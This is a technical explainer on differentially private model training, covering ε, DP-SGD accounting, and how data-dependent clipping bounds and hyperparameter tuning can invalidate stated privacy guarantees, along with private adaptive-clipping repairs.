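# Tuning on private data: when differentially private training keeps its stated privacy guarantee

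## What the stated ε covers and what DP-SGD assumes

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for limiting what a published result can reveal about any single record in the data behind it. Machine learning needs such a limit because models memorise. Papernot and Steinke (2021) note in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that a trained model can repeat excerpts of its training data when someone probes it. A developer who trains a model with DP publishes the model with a number called ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means a tighter limit. The usual training method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), modifies ordinary training by capping the influence of each example and adding random noise. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave DP-SGD the form that deep learning still uses.

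The hyperparameters of a training run, such as the step size, the number of steps and the cap on each example's gradient, must be chosen before the run starts. People mostly find good values by trial, often on the same private data that the noise is there to protect. The proof behind ε treats these values as already fixed. Whether the published ε still holds when the choice is included depends on how the data was used to make it.

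### Reading ε

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-DP if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

When δ is zero, ε limits how much an observer can learn from the trained model about whether Alice's record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the model equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. DP keeps that ratio to at most e^ε. At ε = 1 this is about 2.72, so even odds can become at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%, and a 1% probability can rise to at most 2.7%. At ε = 8, the level at which Abadi and colleagues reached their best accuracy, the factor is 2,981, and even odds can become near certainty. These are upper bounds, and they hold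 even against an observer who controls all the other training records.

The δ term allows for rare outputs on which the limit set by ε fails. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes the worst case, in which an algorithm exposes each record with probability δ and therefore exposes δn of n records on average. For this reason, practitioners usually keep δ well below 1/n.

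The meaning of ε depends a good deal on what counts as "one record". The same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record rather than by adding or removing one. If each person contributes up to 20 examples but the guarantee protects single examples, each person gets much weaker protection. Ponomareva and colleagues work out such a case, in which ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 per person.

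### Sensitivity, noise and the rules for adding up

The sensitivity of a computed quantity is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. This maximum is over every possible pair of neighbours, so it does not depend on the dataset in hand. A count of records has sensitivity 1. A sum of numbers that may take any value has infinite sensitivity, since the extra record could be arbitrarily large. The same is true of a sum of neural network gradients. Most DP methods need data with known bounds, as *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out, so somebody must impose bounds on data that has none.

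Once the sensitivity is bounded, the Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to the quantity and releases the result. The noise has a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity, where σ is the noise multiplier. For one sum released at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical formula σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε gives a noise multiplier of about 9.7.

Training uses the private data thousands of times, so the stated guarantee has to account for the combined privacy loss. By the composition rule, several DP computations on the same data are together still DP, but with a weaker guarantee. In the simplest version, their ε's add, and so do their δ's. By the post-processing rule, anything done to a DP output without going back to the private data causes no further privacy loss.

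Plain addition of ε's overstates the cost of many small noisy steps. Rényi DP (RDP) gives a tighter count by measuring the distance between the output distributions P and Q on two neighbouring datasets with the Rényi divergence of some order λ > 1:

$$D_\lambda(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\lambda}\right].$$

If this is at most r for all neighbours, the algorithm is (λ, r)-RDP. Over a sequence of steps, the values of r at the same λ add. To convert the total r back to an (ε, δ) guarantee, one computes ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) for several orders λ and keeps the smallest result.

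### One step of DP-SGD

At step t the model has parameters θₜ. The algorithm draws a batch Bₜ by including each training example independently with probability q, the sampling rate. It computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each example separately, and scales down any gradient longer than the clipping bound C until its length is exactly C. Then it sums the gradients, adds noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by the expected batch size L, and moves the parameters against the result by a learning rate ηₜ:

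$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{L}\left(\sum_{i\in B_t}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

With C = 4 and σ = 4, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 10 to length 4 and leaves one of length 3 unchanged. Adding or removing any one example then changes the sum by at most 4, while the noise has standard deviation 16 in each coordinate. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before summing. Ordinary deep learning often clips the averaged gradient instead, for stability, but a single extreme example could then still change the average a lot.

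After the noise is added in each step, the division by L, the multiplication by ηₜ and the parameter update are all post-processing. The next step computes its gradients at θₜ₊₁, which is already a DP output. Strictly, the guarantee covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients, and it extends to the final model because that model is a function of the sequence.

### What goes into the calculation of ε

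A privacy accountant calculates ε from σ, q, the number of steps T, and δ. The clipping bound C is not an input, because dividing the noisy sum by C always gives a sum of vectors of length at most 1 plus noise of standard deviation σ. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) therefore describes a single step using only q and σ.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their accountant returns ε ≈ 1.26, where the best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34. One can nearly reproduce the figure by hand. Keeping only the leading term of their proof, the RDP cost of one step at order λ is about

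$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{q^2}{1-q}\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right),$$

which over 10,000 steps comes to 0.0326λ. At λ = 20 that is 0.65. The conversion adds ln(100,000)/19, or 0.61, and the total is 1.26.

This arithmetic is the same whether the model classifies handwritten digits or hospital records. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise notes that, under its accounting for models that learn from rewards, two tasks with equal dataset size, batch size, number of rounds and target ε get the same noise and certified budget, "whatever their prompts, verifier, or loss".

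| Setting | Enters the calculation? | Its place in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | Yes | Sets the cost of each step |
| Sampling rate q | Yes | Lowers the cost, if batches really are independent random draws |
| Number of steps T | Yes | Multiplies the RDP cost |
| δ | Yes | Conventional, from the size of the dataset |
| Clipping bound C | No | Cancels against the noise |
| Learning rate and its schedule | No | Acts on gradients that already carry noise |
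| Architecture and loss | No | Clipping works on any gradient |
| How anyone chose the above | No | The proof takes the choice as given |

Accountants have improved since 2016, but this list remains much the same. Newer accountants track the full distribution of the privacy loss, while RDP tracks a summary of it. For a run of 100 passes over a million examples, with batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, Ponomareva and colleagues get ε = 4.95 from RDP and 4.62 from the newer method. However, in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, Bok (2026) derives an RDP bound that is tighter than the newer method's for some settings when batches have a fixed size. These differences affect how much noise a developer must add, but they don't account for how the learning rate was chosen.

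The row for q shows how a privacy calculation can be correct but assume a different sampling method from the one used in training. Most training code shuffles the data and reads it in batches of fixed size, because independent random draws from a huge dataset are awkward to engineer. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, which presents Google's library for DP training, write that this substitution invalidates a guarantee computed for random draws. Ponomareva and colleagues trace the mismatch to the experiments in the 2016 paper that introduced the method. The mismatch is not visible during training. A bug in ordinary machine learning tends to show up as a model that fails to learn, but McKenna and colleagues warn that a broken privacy mechanism often "works *too well*", with smooth training and rising accuracy.

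### A constant, or a function of earlier DP outputs

The last row of the table contains a stronger, implicit assumption that comes from the composition proof. The proof takes the ratio between the probability of a run's whole sequence of outputs under D and its probability under D′. The logarithm of that ratio is a sum with one term per step, and each term compares the same step on the two datasets, *given the same earlier outputs*. The accountant bounds each term and adds the bounds.

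Since the bound on each term must hold for every possible history of outputs, a step may depend on that history. Abadi and colleagues say so explicitly: their theorem still holds when earlier public outputs determine which mechanism comes next. Bok writes the same condition as a bound that holds "for all θ", where θ is whatever the previous steps produced. So a learning rate that drops once the noisy gradients become small is free. (The number of steps and the noise level need more care, since they determine the cost itself, and the 2016 paper fixes both in advance.)

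For the stated ε to hold, each setting must be either a constant or a function of earlier DP outputs. If a setting depends on the private data in any other way, step t can use different settings on D and D′. The proof does not cover this case, because the accountant's bound assumes that step t uses the same settings on both datasets.

Let H(D) be the settings that result from whatever the developer did with the data before the run, and let M_h(D) be a training run with settings h. For any fixed h, the accountant compares M_h(D) with M_h(D′). But the developer releases M_{H(D)}(D), which should be compared with M_{H(D′)}(D′). If H is constant, the two comparisons are the same. If H is itself DP, composition applies, and its simplest form adds the ε of H to the ε of the run. If H is neither constant nor DP, the accountant's ε doesn't limit what the release reveals.

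In an extreme example, a developer sets the learning rate to 0.050 if Alice's record is in the data and 0.051 if it is not, trains with σ = 4 as above, and publishes the learning rate with the model. Training at either fixed learning rate would be DP with ε ≈ 1.26, but anyone who reads the published learning rate and knows the rule can tell whether Alice's record was used. Real tuning is nothing like this, and Papernot and Steinke describe hyperparameters as a "narrow channel" for private information. That suggests the leak is small, but it doesn't prove that the 1.26 bound still holds. A guarantee for the released model has to cover every step from the data to the release, including tuning.

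### Where a setting can come from

In the 2016 paper's image experiments, CIFAR-10 stands in for the private data, and the network's convolutional layers are pretrained on CIFAR-100, which the paper treats as public. What the developer learns from CIFAR-100 does not weaken the privacy guarantee for CIFAR-10, and neither do settings fixed by convention. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend, where possible, doing the whole search on public data that resembles the private data, or accepting reasonable defaults. Developers of very large models often accept defaults anyway because a search would take too much computing. However, datasets that anyone can download may still contain private information, so they are not always safe to treat as public.

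In the experiments on handwritten digits, the network first projects each image onto 60 directions that capture most of the variation in the data. Because those directions depend on the private images, they are computed with a DP algorithm that adds its own noise. This step adds to the privacy loss but improves accuracy by about two percentage points. Composition permits this use of one DP computation's output in another. A hyperparameter search can take the same form if every trial run is DP and the final ε covers all of them. Papernot and Steinke reduce the privacy loss of such a search by making the number of runs random.

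Developers can also choose settings by inspecting the private data directly. For CIFAR-10, Abadi and colleagues inspected the gradients, saw that those of one layer were about twice as long as those of the others, and kept that ratio when they tried several clipping bounds between 3 and 10. They also tried three batch sizes. In general, they advise setting the clipping bound C to the median length of the unclipped gradients, which is also computed from the private data. This harms nobody when the data are benchmark images, but with medical records the same habits would put the developer in the case where H is neither constant nor DP. Papernot and Steinke call it common practice to tune without any privacy protection and then train a final model with DP at the best settings.

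It can be hard to separate hyperparameters chosen by convention from those chosen by looking at the private data. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an engineer who has worked with a company's dataset for years and picks starting values that are "probably pretty good". Those values carry traces of the data, and Ponomareva and colleagues concede that precise accounting for them is likely impossible. They are not very worried about this risk, because they think it matters most that the released model is trained with DP at all. That is plausible as a judgment about where most leakage comes from, but it doesn't settle what the published ε means. They therefore ask developers to state which uses of the private data their ε covers. At a minimum, developers should report an ε for the final training run, and ideally also a second, larger ε that includes the tuning.

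## Why a clipping bound computed from the private data breaks the proof

The clipping bound C cancels out of the accountant's calculation only if it is a constant or a function of earlier DP outputs. If a developer instead computes a bound C(D) from the private data D, one record can change the output of a training step by far more than the accountant allows for.

Developers have good reason to look at the data before choosing the clipping bound C. A small C distorts the sum of gradients, while a large C adds too much noise, since the noise has standard deviation σC. Joseph and Kulesza (2026) observe in *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* that the DP literature usually assumes the operator already knows a good bound. That is reasonable for human ages or heights, but gradient norms are harder to guess. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) note in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive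 Clipping* that these norms depend on the architecture, the loss, the amount of data and the learning rate, among other things.

### Rules that read C off the data

The simplest rule sets C to the largest gradient norm present, so that clipping discards nothing. Another sets C to the average norm in the current batch. The best-known rule, from Abadi and colleagues, sets C to the median norm. They gave no private way to compute the median and, as Andrew and colleagues point out, did not test the rule.

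The median rule is still in use. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026) applies it to federated learning, where each participant trains on its own data and shares only model updates. In every round, each participant computes the exact median of its gradient norms for each layer, clips its gradients to that median and scales the noise to it.

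A developer can also get C from a non-private pilot run. *Crowding Out The Noise*, a 2025 paper on how groups of users can influence a privately trained model, sets C to the median gradient norm that a non-private learner produces after a few epochs. C then depends on the data through a whole training run, and no simple formula limits how much one record can change it.

### The size of the noise gives C away

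Suppose the clipping bounds C(D) and C(D′) differ by 1% for two neighbouring datasets D and D′. A single example can cause this difference if C is the average gradient norm. If a batch holds 100 gradients of norm 1, adding one of norm 2 raises the average norm from 1 to 102/101, or about 1.01.

The noise then has standard deviation s = σC(D) on one dataset and (1 + κ)s on the other, with κ = 0.01. An observer who knows all the other records can compute the clipped sum under either hypothesis and subtract it, which leaves the noise. A 1% difference in scale is almost impossible to detect from a single coordinate. But DP-SGD adds independent noise to every parameter, and with a million parameters the observer can measure the noise level to within about 0.07%.

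The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the leak. It is the average, over outputs from one distribution, of the logarithm of the probability ratio that DP is supposed to bound. For one coordinate z, the logarithm of the ratio of the two noise densities is

$$\ln(1+\kappa)-\frac{z^2}{2s^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\kappa)^2}\right).$$

Under the narrower distribution z² averages s². Over d independent coordinates the divergence is therefore

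$$d\left(\ln(1+\kappa)+\frac{1}{2(1+\kappa)^2}-\frac12\right)\approx d\,\kappa^2 .$$

With d = 1,000,000 and κ = 0.01, the average log-ratio is about 100 nats (98 without the approximation), where each nat multiplies the odds by e. The standard deviation is only 14, so the log-ratio almost never comes near 1.26, the accountant's limit for all 10,000 steps in the earlier example. Reducing the average to 1 nat would require lowering κ to 1/√d, or 0.001.

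Small models leak much less this way. Wei and colleagues test their method on a regression with three parameters, where a 1% change in the noise scale leaks only 0.0003 nats. But they use Laplace noise and state a guarantee with no δ. The ratio of two Laplace densities with different scales grows without limit in the tails, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0, however small the change in scale. They report that the median rule reaches a given accuracy at ε = 0.1 where a fixed bound needs ε = 0.4, but this comparison means little if 0.1 isn't a valid ε for the median rule.

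### Moving C changes how every other record is clipped

Changing C also changes the sum to which the noise is added. Suppose a batch has 100 gradients that all point in the same direction, 50 with norm 1 and 50 with norm 2, and C is the lower median of the norms (the smaller of the two middle values when the count is even). The middle values are 1 and 2, so C = 1. After clipping, every gradient has norm 1 and the sum has norm 100.

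Adding one record whose gradient has norm 2 changes the bound. The median of the 101 norms is the 51st smallest, which is 2, so C = 2 and no gradient is clipped. The sum becomes 50 × 1 + 51 × 2 = 152, an increase of 52. The new record contributes 2 of that increase, and the other 50 comes from existing records whose gradients the old bound had clipped from norm 2 to norm 1.

The accountant assumes that one record changes the sum by at most C, which is 2 even at the larger value. At σ = 4, that bound is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. Here, adding one record changes the sum by 52, while the noise has standard deviation 4 before the addition and 8 after it. The change is therefore 13 or 6.5 standard deviations, which is large enough to detect from a single coordinate.

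Dividing the sum by C before adding noise of standard deviation σ does not repair the proof. The noise level is then the same on both datasets, so it no longer reveals C. But the normalised sum falls from 100/1 = 100 to 152/2 = 76, a change of 24, and the accountant's calculation is valid only for changes of at most 1. For a constant C, normalising is harmless because it divides both sums by the same number.

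The other rules fail in the same way, but on different data. In each row below, all gradients again point in the same direction.

| Rule for C | Norms before | Norm added | C | Clipped sum | Sum divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower median | 50 of 1, 50 of 2 | 2 | 1 → 2 | 100 → 152 | 100 → 76 |
| Average | 100 of 1 | 1,000 | 1 → 10.9 | 100 → 110.9 | 100 → 10.2 |
| Maximum | 100 of 1 | 1,000 | 1 → 1,000 | 100 → 1,100 | 100 → 1.1 |

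In practice gradient norms are usually less lumpy than in the median example.

Suppose instead that 10,000 norms are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The lower median is 1.5, and adding one record of norm 2 moves it to 1.5001. The resulting change in noise level contributes only 0.004 nats at a million parameters. But about 5,000 gradients are longer than the bound, and each now contributes 0.0001 more. If all the gradients point the same way, this adds 0.5 to the new record's own 1.5, so the sum moves by 2.0, while the privacy accounting assumes 1.5. With ten times as many records, the median moves a tenth as far but ten times as many gradients are affected, so the extra movement stays the same. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, most of the extra 0.5 cancels.

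Real norms can be much more spread out than that. In one experiment in *Crowding Out The Noise*, the 25th percentile of the gradient norms was 0.44 and the 50th was 21.83. If the norms between those two values were evenly spaced and the gradients all pointed in the same direction, moving the median by one record would shift the rest of the sum by about 43, twice the clipping bound.

### Where the usual proof goes wrong

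Wei and colleagues argue that, conditioned on the threshold C, the step is the standard Laplace mechanism with a known sensitivity and is therefore DP. But if C(D) = 1 and C(D′) = 2, there is no common value of C to condition on.

*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) uses very similar wording correctly. It computes the bound for each step from fixed settings and DP outputs already released, never from raw gradient norms, so conditioning on the bound is valid.

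*An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) adjusts the clipping bound on the server using statistics of update norms, and argues that the guarantee survives because noise is added after clipping. That reason is not enough by itself. The rule is safe if the server computes those statistics from updates that already carry noise, but not if it uses the raw norms.

### Why no deterministic rule escapes

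The problem in the examples above arises with any deterministic rule that gives different clipping bounds on different datasets. Suppose such a rule gives C = 1 on a dataset D and C = 2 on a dataset E, which may be entirely different from D. We can turn D into E by removing and adding one record at a time. C starts at 1 and ends at 2, so it must change at some step, and the datasets just before and after that step are neighbours with different values of C.

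If the developer publishes C, an observer can tell those two neighbours apart with certainty. Outputs with the first value of C have probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on the other, so the definition of DP requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. This holds only if δ = 1, which gives no privacy guarantee. A deterministic rule for choosing C can therefore satisfy DP with δ < 1 only if it gives the same C for every dataset.

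Making C change only gradually with the data does not avoid the problem, even if C stays secret. Let D be 100 gradients of norm 1 and E be 100 gradients of norm 2, so that 200 removals and additions turn D into E. Since C doubles between D and E, at least one of those steps changes it by 0.35% or more. With a million parameters, the noise level alone then leaks about 12 nats.

Sampling random batches gives little protection here. Suppose every gradient except Alice's has norm 1, and the clipping bound C is the average gradient norm in the batch. C then differs from 1 whenever the batch includes Alice, and only then. At a sampling rate of 1%, each step therefore exposes her with probability 0.01, and over 10,000 steps she is almost certain to be exposed. The probability for a single step is already a thousand times the δ of 10⁻⁵ in the earlier example.

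### One number, or a rounded one

C is a single number, which limits how much it can reveal. If C can take only k values, seeing C alone can multiply someone's chance of guessing any fact about the data by at most k. With eight possible values, a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the contents of Alice's medical record rises to at most eight in a million. But one bit can fully reveal whether Alice's record is in the data at all. DP requires a limit on what can be learned about this for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs in which Alice's record decides the value of C.

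Rounding C, say to the nearest power of two, makes such pairs rarer. On most datasets, one record will not move the median across a rounding boundary, so C stays the same. On a dataset next to a boundary, though, one record can double or halve C. With a million parameters, doubling the noise level leaks about 318,000 nats, compared with 98 for the 1% change without rounding. Rounding therefore reduces leakage on typical data but increases it in the worst case. To claim that the data is far from a boundary, a developer has to check the private data, and that check needs its own privacy guarantee.

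### If only the final model is released

The accountant's ε covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients, but many developers publish only the final parameters. In this case, which researchers call the hidden-state setting, an observer cannot measure the noise of each step separately, and typical leakage falls. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) studies attacks in this setting.

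How much it falls depends on the rule. Suppose C comes from a pilot run and stays constant through training. At every step, DP-SGD adds noise even to any parameters that never receive a gradient, such as the embeddings of words that do not occur in the data. With a constant learning rate η, noise alone moves each such parameter by a random amount with standard deviation ησC√T/L. Thirteen unused words with 768 numbers each give about 10,000 such parameters, enough to estimate C to within 0.7% from the final model alone.

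A clipping bound C recomputed for every batch is better hidden. If Alice's record changes C by 1% in 100 of 10,000 steps, the combined noise level changes by only 0.01%. The small change doesn't prove that training is private, because the shift in the clipped sum also affects the parameters, and in a run of one step the final model reveals the noisy gradient exactly. A developer who relies on keeping the intermediate steps secret needs a separate theorem for the final model, and that theorem must allow C to differ between neighbouring datasets.

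### Local and global sensitivity

This problem predates DP-SGD. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011, the full version of a 2007 conference paper) distinguishes local from global sensitivity. The local sensitivity of a function at a dataset x is the most its value can change between x and any neighbour of x. The standard proof requires the global sensitivity, which is the largest local sensitivity over all datasets.

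Scaling noise to local sensitivity can violate differential privacy, though it often adds much less noise than scaling to global sensitivity. Nissim and colleagues show this with the median, in a setting where neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. Suppose a dataset has five values between 0 and 100. For 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, the median is 0 and no single replacement can change it, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the method adds no noise. For the neighbour 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, the median is also 0, but one replacement can raise it to 100, so the method adds a lot of noise. Any answer other than exactly 0 therefore reveals that it came from the second dataset. Nissim and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise must itself be insensitive to changes in the data.

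A clipping bound of C(D) repeats the mistake of making the noise level depend on the data. C(D) is also not an upper bound on the local sensitivity of the clipped sum, as the jump of 52 showed.

### Repair by smooth sensitivity

The remedy of Nissim and colleagues is to scale the noise to a quantity that changes slowly between neighbours. The β-smooth sensitivity of a function f at x is

$$S^*_{f,\beta}(x)=\max_{y}\;LS_f(y)\,e^{-\beta\,d(x,y)},$$

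where LS is the local sensitivity and d(x, y) is the number of records in which x and y differ. A dangerous dataset y therefore raises the noise at x too, but by less the further away it is. This quantity is never below the local sensitivity at x, and it changes by at most a factor of e^β between neighbours.

Their proof separately handles the two ways the output can change, using half of ε for each. The noise distribution must stay nearly the same after a small shift, which covers the change in the function's value, and after a small stretch, which covers the change in noise level.

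The method can greatly reduce the noise on a single number. With n values spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the noise on the median is of order 1/(ε²n) instead of 1/ε. At n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, that is 0.0004 instead of 2. For a whole gradient, the method is nearly useless. In d dimensions, the theorem for Gaussian noise allows β = ε/(4(d + ln(2/δ))). With a million parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, two datasets would have to differ in about 5.5 million records before the noise level could halve. The theorem gives a sufficient condition and is probably stricter than necessary, but it is more practical to release the median norm by itself, with noise, and use the noisy value as C. By composition, the final ε includes the ε used for that release.

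This also requires an upper limit on gradient norms, because the smooth sensitivity of the median is infinite when values are unbounded. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) makes the related criticism that a single extremely distant outlier can cause enormous noise even when the dataset's local sensitivity is zero.

### Repair by testing first

Dwork and Lei propose a different repair, called propose-test-release. The algorithm proposes a bound on the sensitivity, privately tests whether the bound is adequate for the data, and releases an answer only if the test passes.

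They apply it to the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The algorithm divides the possible values into bins on a logarithmic scale and counts how many records would have to change to move the range out of its bin. That count differs by at most 1 between neighbouring datasets, so a little Laplace noise makes it private. If the noisy count is at most (ln n)² + 1, about 86 for 10,000 records, the algorithm returns no answer from those bins. The range may happen to lie near the edge of a bin, so the algorithm also tries bins shifted by half a width.

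The same test would make a rounded clipping bound safe. Suppose one bin covers medians from 1 up to 2. For the 10,000 evenly spread norms, about 5,000 records would have to change before the median left that bin, so the test passes easily and every neighbour has the same rounded C. For the batch with 50 norms of 1 and 50 of 2, changing one record can move the median out of the bin, so the test would almost certainly fail and the developer would use a default C. The δ term includes the small chance that noise makes the test pass when it should fail.

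Both repairs use some of the privacy budget each time they run, and gradient norms change during training, so a bound computed once at the start may soon be a poor one. Andrew and colleagues add that in federated learning, smooth sensitivity would require participants to send their unclipped updates to the server in every round, which rules out cryptographic protocols that show the server only the sum. They therefore estimate a quantile of the norms privately as training proceeds.

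## Clipping bounds that adapt under differential privacy

A training run can adjust C to its own gradient norms and keep its privacy guarantee if it adds noise to all information about the norms before using it. Andrew and colleagues (posted 2019, published 2021) do this in federated learning by having each participant send one extra bit. Their method protects whole users, so C limits the length of each participant's model update rather than the length of a single example's gradient.

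### One bit per participant

Suppose a developer wants C to sit at the quantile γ of the update norms, for example at the median (γ = 0.5). Each round t then has four steps:

1. The server draws each of n users with probability q and sends them the current model and the current bound Cᵗ.
2. Each participant returns its update, clipped to Cᵗ, and a bit. The bit is 1 if the update was short enough to need no clipping and 0 otherwise.
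3. The server sums the bits, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_b and divides by the expected number of participants, qn. The result b̃ is a noisy estimate of the fraction of unclipped updates.
4. The server computes the bound for the next round:

$$C^{t+1}=C^t\cdot\exp\!\big(-\eta_C(\tilde b^{\,t}-\gamma)\big).$$

With γ = 0.5 and η_C = 0.2, C falls by about 6% after a round in which 80% of updates were unclipped, and rises by about 10% after a round in which every update was clipped.

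The rule is a form of gradient descent. For a norm X, take the loss (1 − γ)(C − X) if X ≤ C and γ(X − C) otherwise. Its slope in C is 1 − γ or −γ respectively, so the average slope is Pr[X ≤ C] − γ, which is zero exactly when C is at the desired quantile. The server therefore needs only the fraction of updates with norm at most C, not the norms themselves. Ordinary gradient descent would subtract η_C(b̃ − γ) from C, which is slow if C starts at the wrong order of magnitude and can push a small C below zero. The exponential version changes C by a percentage, so it works at any scale.

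### What the bits cost

The bits use some of the privacy budget. To find out how much, treat a user's update and bit as one longer vector. First subtract ½ from every bit, so that adding or removing a user changes the sum of the bits by ½ instead of by up to 1. (The server adds the ½ back after dividing.) Let the noise on the updates have standard deviation z_Δ·C. If we divide each part of the vector by its own noise level, every coordinate has noise of standard deviation 1, and one user contributes a vector of squared length at most

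$$\frac{1}{z_\Delta^2}+\frac{1}{(2\sigma_b)^2}.$$

A single Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier z, scaled in the same way, has contributions of squared length at most 1/z². Setting the two equal gives

$$z_\Delta=\left(z^{-2}-(2\sigma_b)^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The developer gives z to the accountant and adds noise to the updates with the slightly larger multiplier z_Δ.

Andrew and colleagues recommend σ_b = qn/20. With 100 participants per round, σ_b is 5, and for z = 1 the formula gives 1/√0.99, or about 1.005, so adaptive clipping adds 0.5% more noise to the updates. The estimated fraction is within 0.1 of the true one in 95% of rounds, and an error of 0.15 changes C by only 3%. The percentage of added noise is larger with a higher z or fewer participants. It is 9% for z = 4 with 100 participants, and 15% for z = 1 with 20.

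However, the code has to subtract the ½. The paper's pseudocode adds the noise to the original bits of 0 and 1 but uses the formula for the shifted bits. In the example with 100 participants, implementing the pseudocode exactly as written gives an effective noise multiplier of 0.985 instead of 1, so the actual ε is slightly larger than the one the accountant computes.

### Why the proof now holds

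The next bound depends only on the current bound, the noisy fraction b̃ and some constants, so it is a function of earlier DP outputs. C is therefore the same for two neighbouring datasets with the same history of outputs. In the earlier example with the exact median, adding one gradient moved the clipped sum by 52. If the earlier outputs give C = 1, the same addition moves that sum by only 1, and the shifted sum of the bits by ½. The new record still influences the next bound, but only through b̃, whose privacy loss is already included in the accounting.

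### Six federated tasks

Andrew and colleagues tested the median as a target on six public tasks with 100 participants per round. On each task they used the largest noise level that kept the result within 5% of the noiseless one. They compared this target with the best of five fixed bounds, spread over the range of norms seen in an adaptive run without noise. The comparison favored the fixed bound because it was chosen using information from completed runs.

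| Task | Best fixed bound | Result with median clipping | Result with best fixed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.98 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Handwritten characters | 0.37 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Image reconstruction (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Shakespeare text | 0.95 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 0.30 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Stack Overflow, logistic regression | 16.0 | 51.5 | 56.1 |

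Median clipping did worse only on the last task, where very aggressive clipping worked best. The lowest of the five fixed bounds was 16.0, and the next lowest, 27.3, scored more than three points lower on the validation data.

The noise multipliers in these tests were between 0.01 and 0.1, far too small for useful privacy with 100 participants. Andrew and colleagues argue that the results would hold for larger groups with more noise. With a million users, they estimate that 570 to 8,550 participants per round would be enough for ε = 5. The experiments are evidence that the median is a good bound, but they don't test the 0.5% figure, which comes only from the formula, because the bits required almost no extra noise at the tested levels.

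### Estimating more than a quantile

In centralised training, where one developer holds all the data, a run can estimate the whole distribution of gradient norms. *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the norms of each batch into 20 bins, adds noise to every count and chooses the next C from the noisy histogram. Each example changes only one count, by 1. The noise is split as before, but with σ_H, the noise on the counts, in place of 2σ_b. With the default σ_H = 5, a run with σ = 1 needs 2% more noise on the gradients.

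One version of DC-SGD reads a percentile off the histogram. The other needs no target percentile. For each of 20 candidate bounds, it estimates the total error from noise and clipping,

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2C^2d}{B^2}+\text{average of }\max(\|g\|-C,\,0)^2,$$

where σ_T is the noise multiplier for the gradients, d is the number of parameters and B is the expected batch size. It then picks the candidate with the smallest estimate.

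This version's headline result is a gain of 10.62 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, from 33.30% with ordinary DP-SGD to 43.92%. Nearly all of that gain comes from skipping the search for C, because DP-SGD had to split its privacy budget among the trial runs in that search. When tuning used none of either method's privacy budget, the scores were 43.72% and 44.07%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

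The comparison also puts quantile clipping at a disadvantage. It includes the privacy loss from searching over 45 combinations of γ and η_C for the method of Andrew and colleagues, although they recommend default values for both. This lowers the method's accuracy from 44.15% to 25.73%. DC-SGD also has defaults, such as σ_H and the number of bins, but Wei, Li and colleagues include no privacy loss for choosing those.

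Both methods use only the lengths of the gradients. When a few vectors are far longer than the rest, their directions matter too, because long vectors that point in different directions mostly cancel, and clipping them loses little. The method of Joseph and Kulesza takes direction into account. It tries a rising sequence of bounds, each 0.1% above the one before. At each bound, it shrinks every vector that is still too long to length 1 and measures the length of the sum of these shrunken vectors. Adding or removing one record changes this length by at most 1. A standard DP algorithm, AboveThreshold, adds noise to both this length and a threshold, and stops at the first bound where the noisy length is below the noisy threshold. Since the algorithm outputs only the bound where it stopped, the privacy loss does not grow with the number of bounds it tries.

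On ten heavy-tailed datasets, such as music listening histories, the error of the resulting sum was at most 1.32 times the error with the best possible bound. Clipping at the 99th percentile gave errors up to 137 times as large. The best bound ranged from the bottom 1% of the norms to the 99th percentile, so no single target quantile would have suited all ten datasets.

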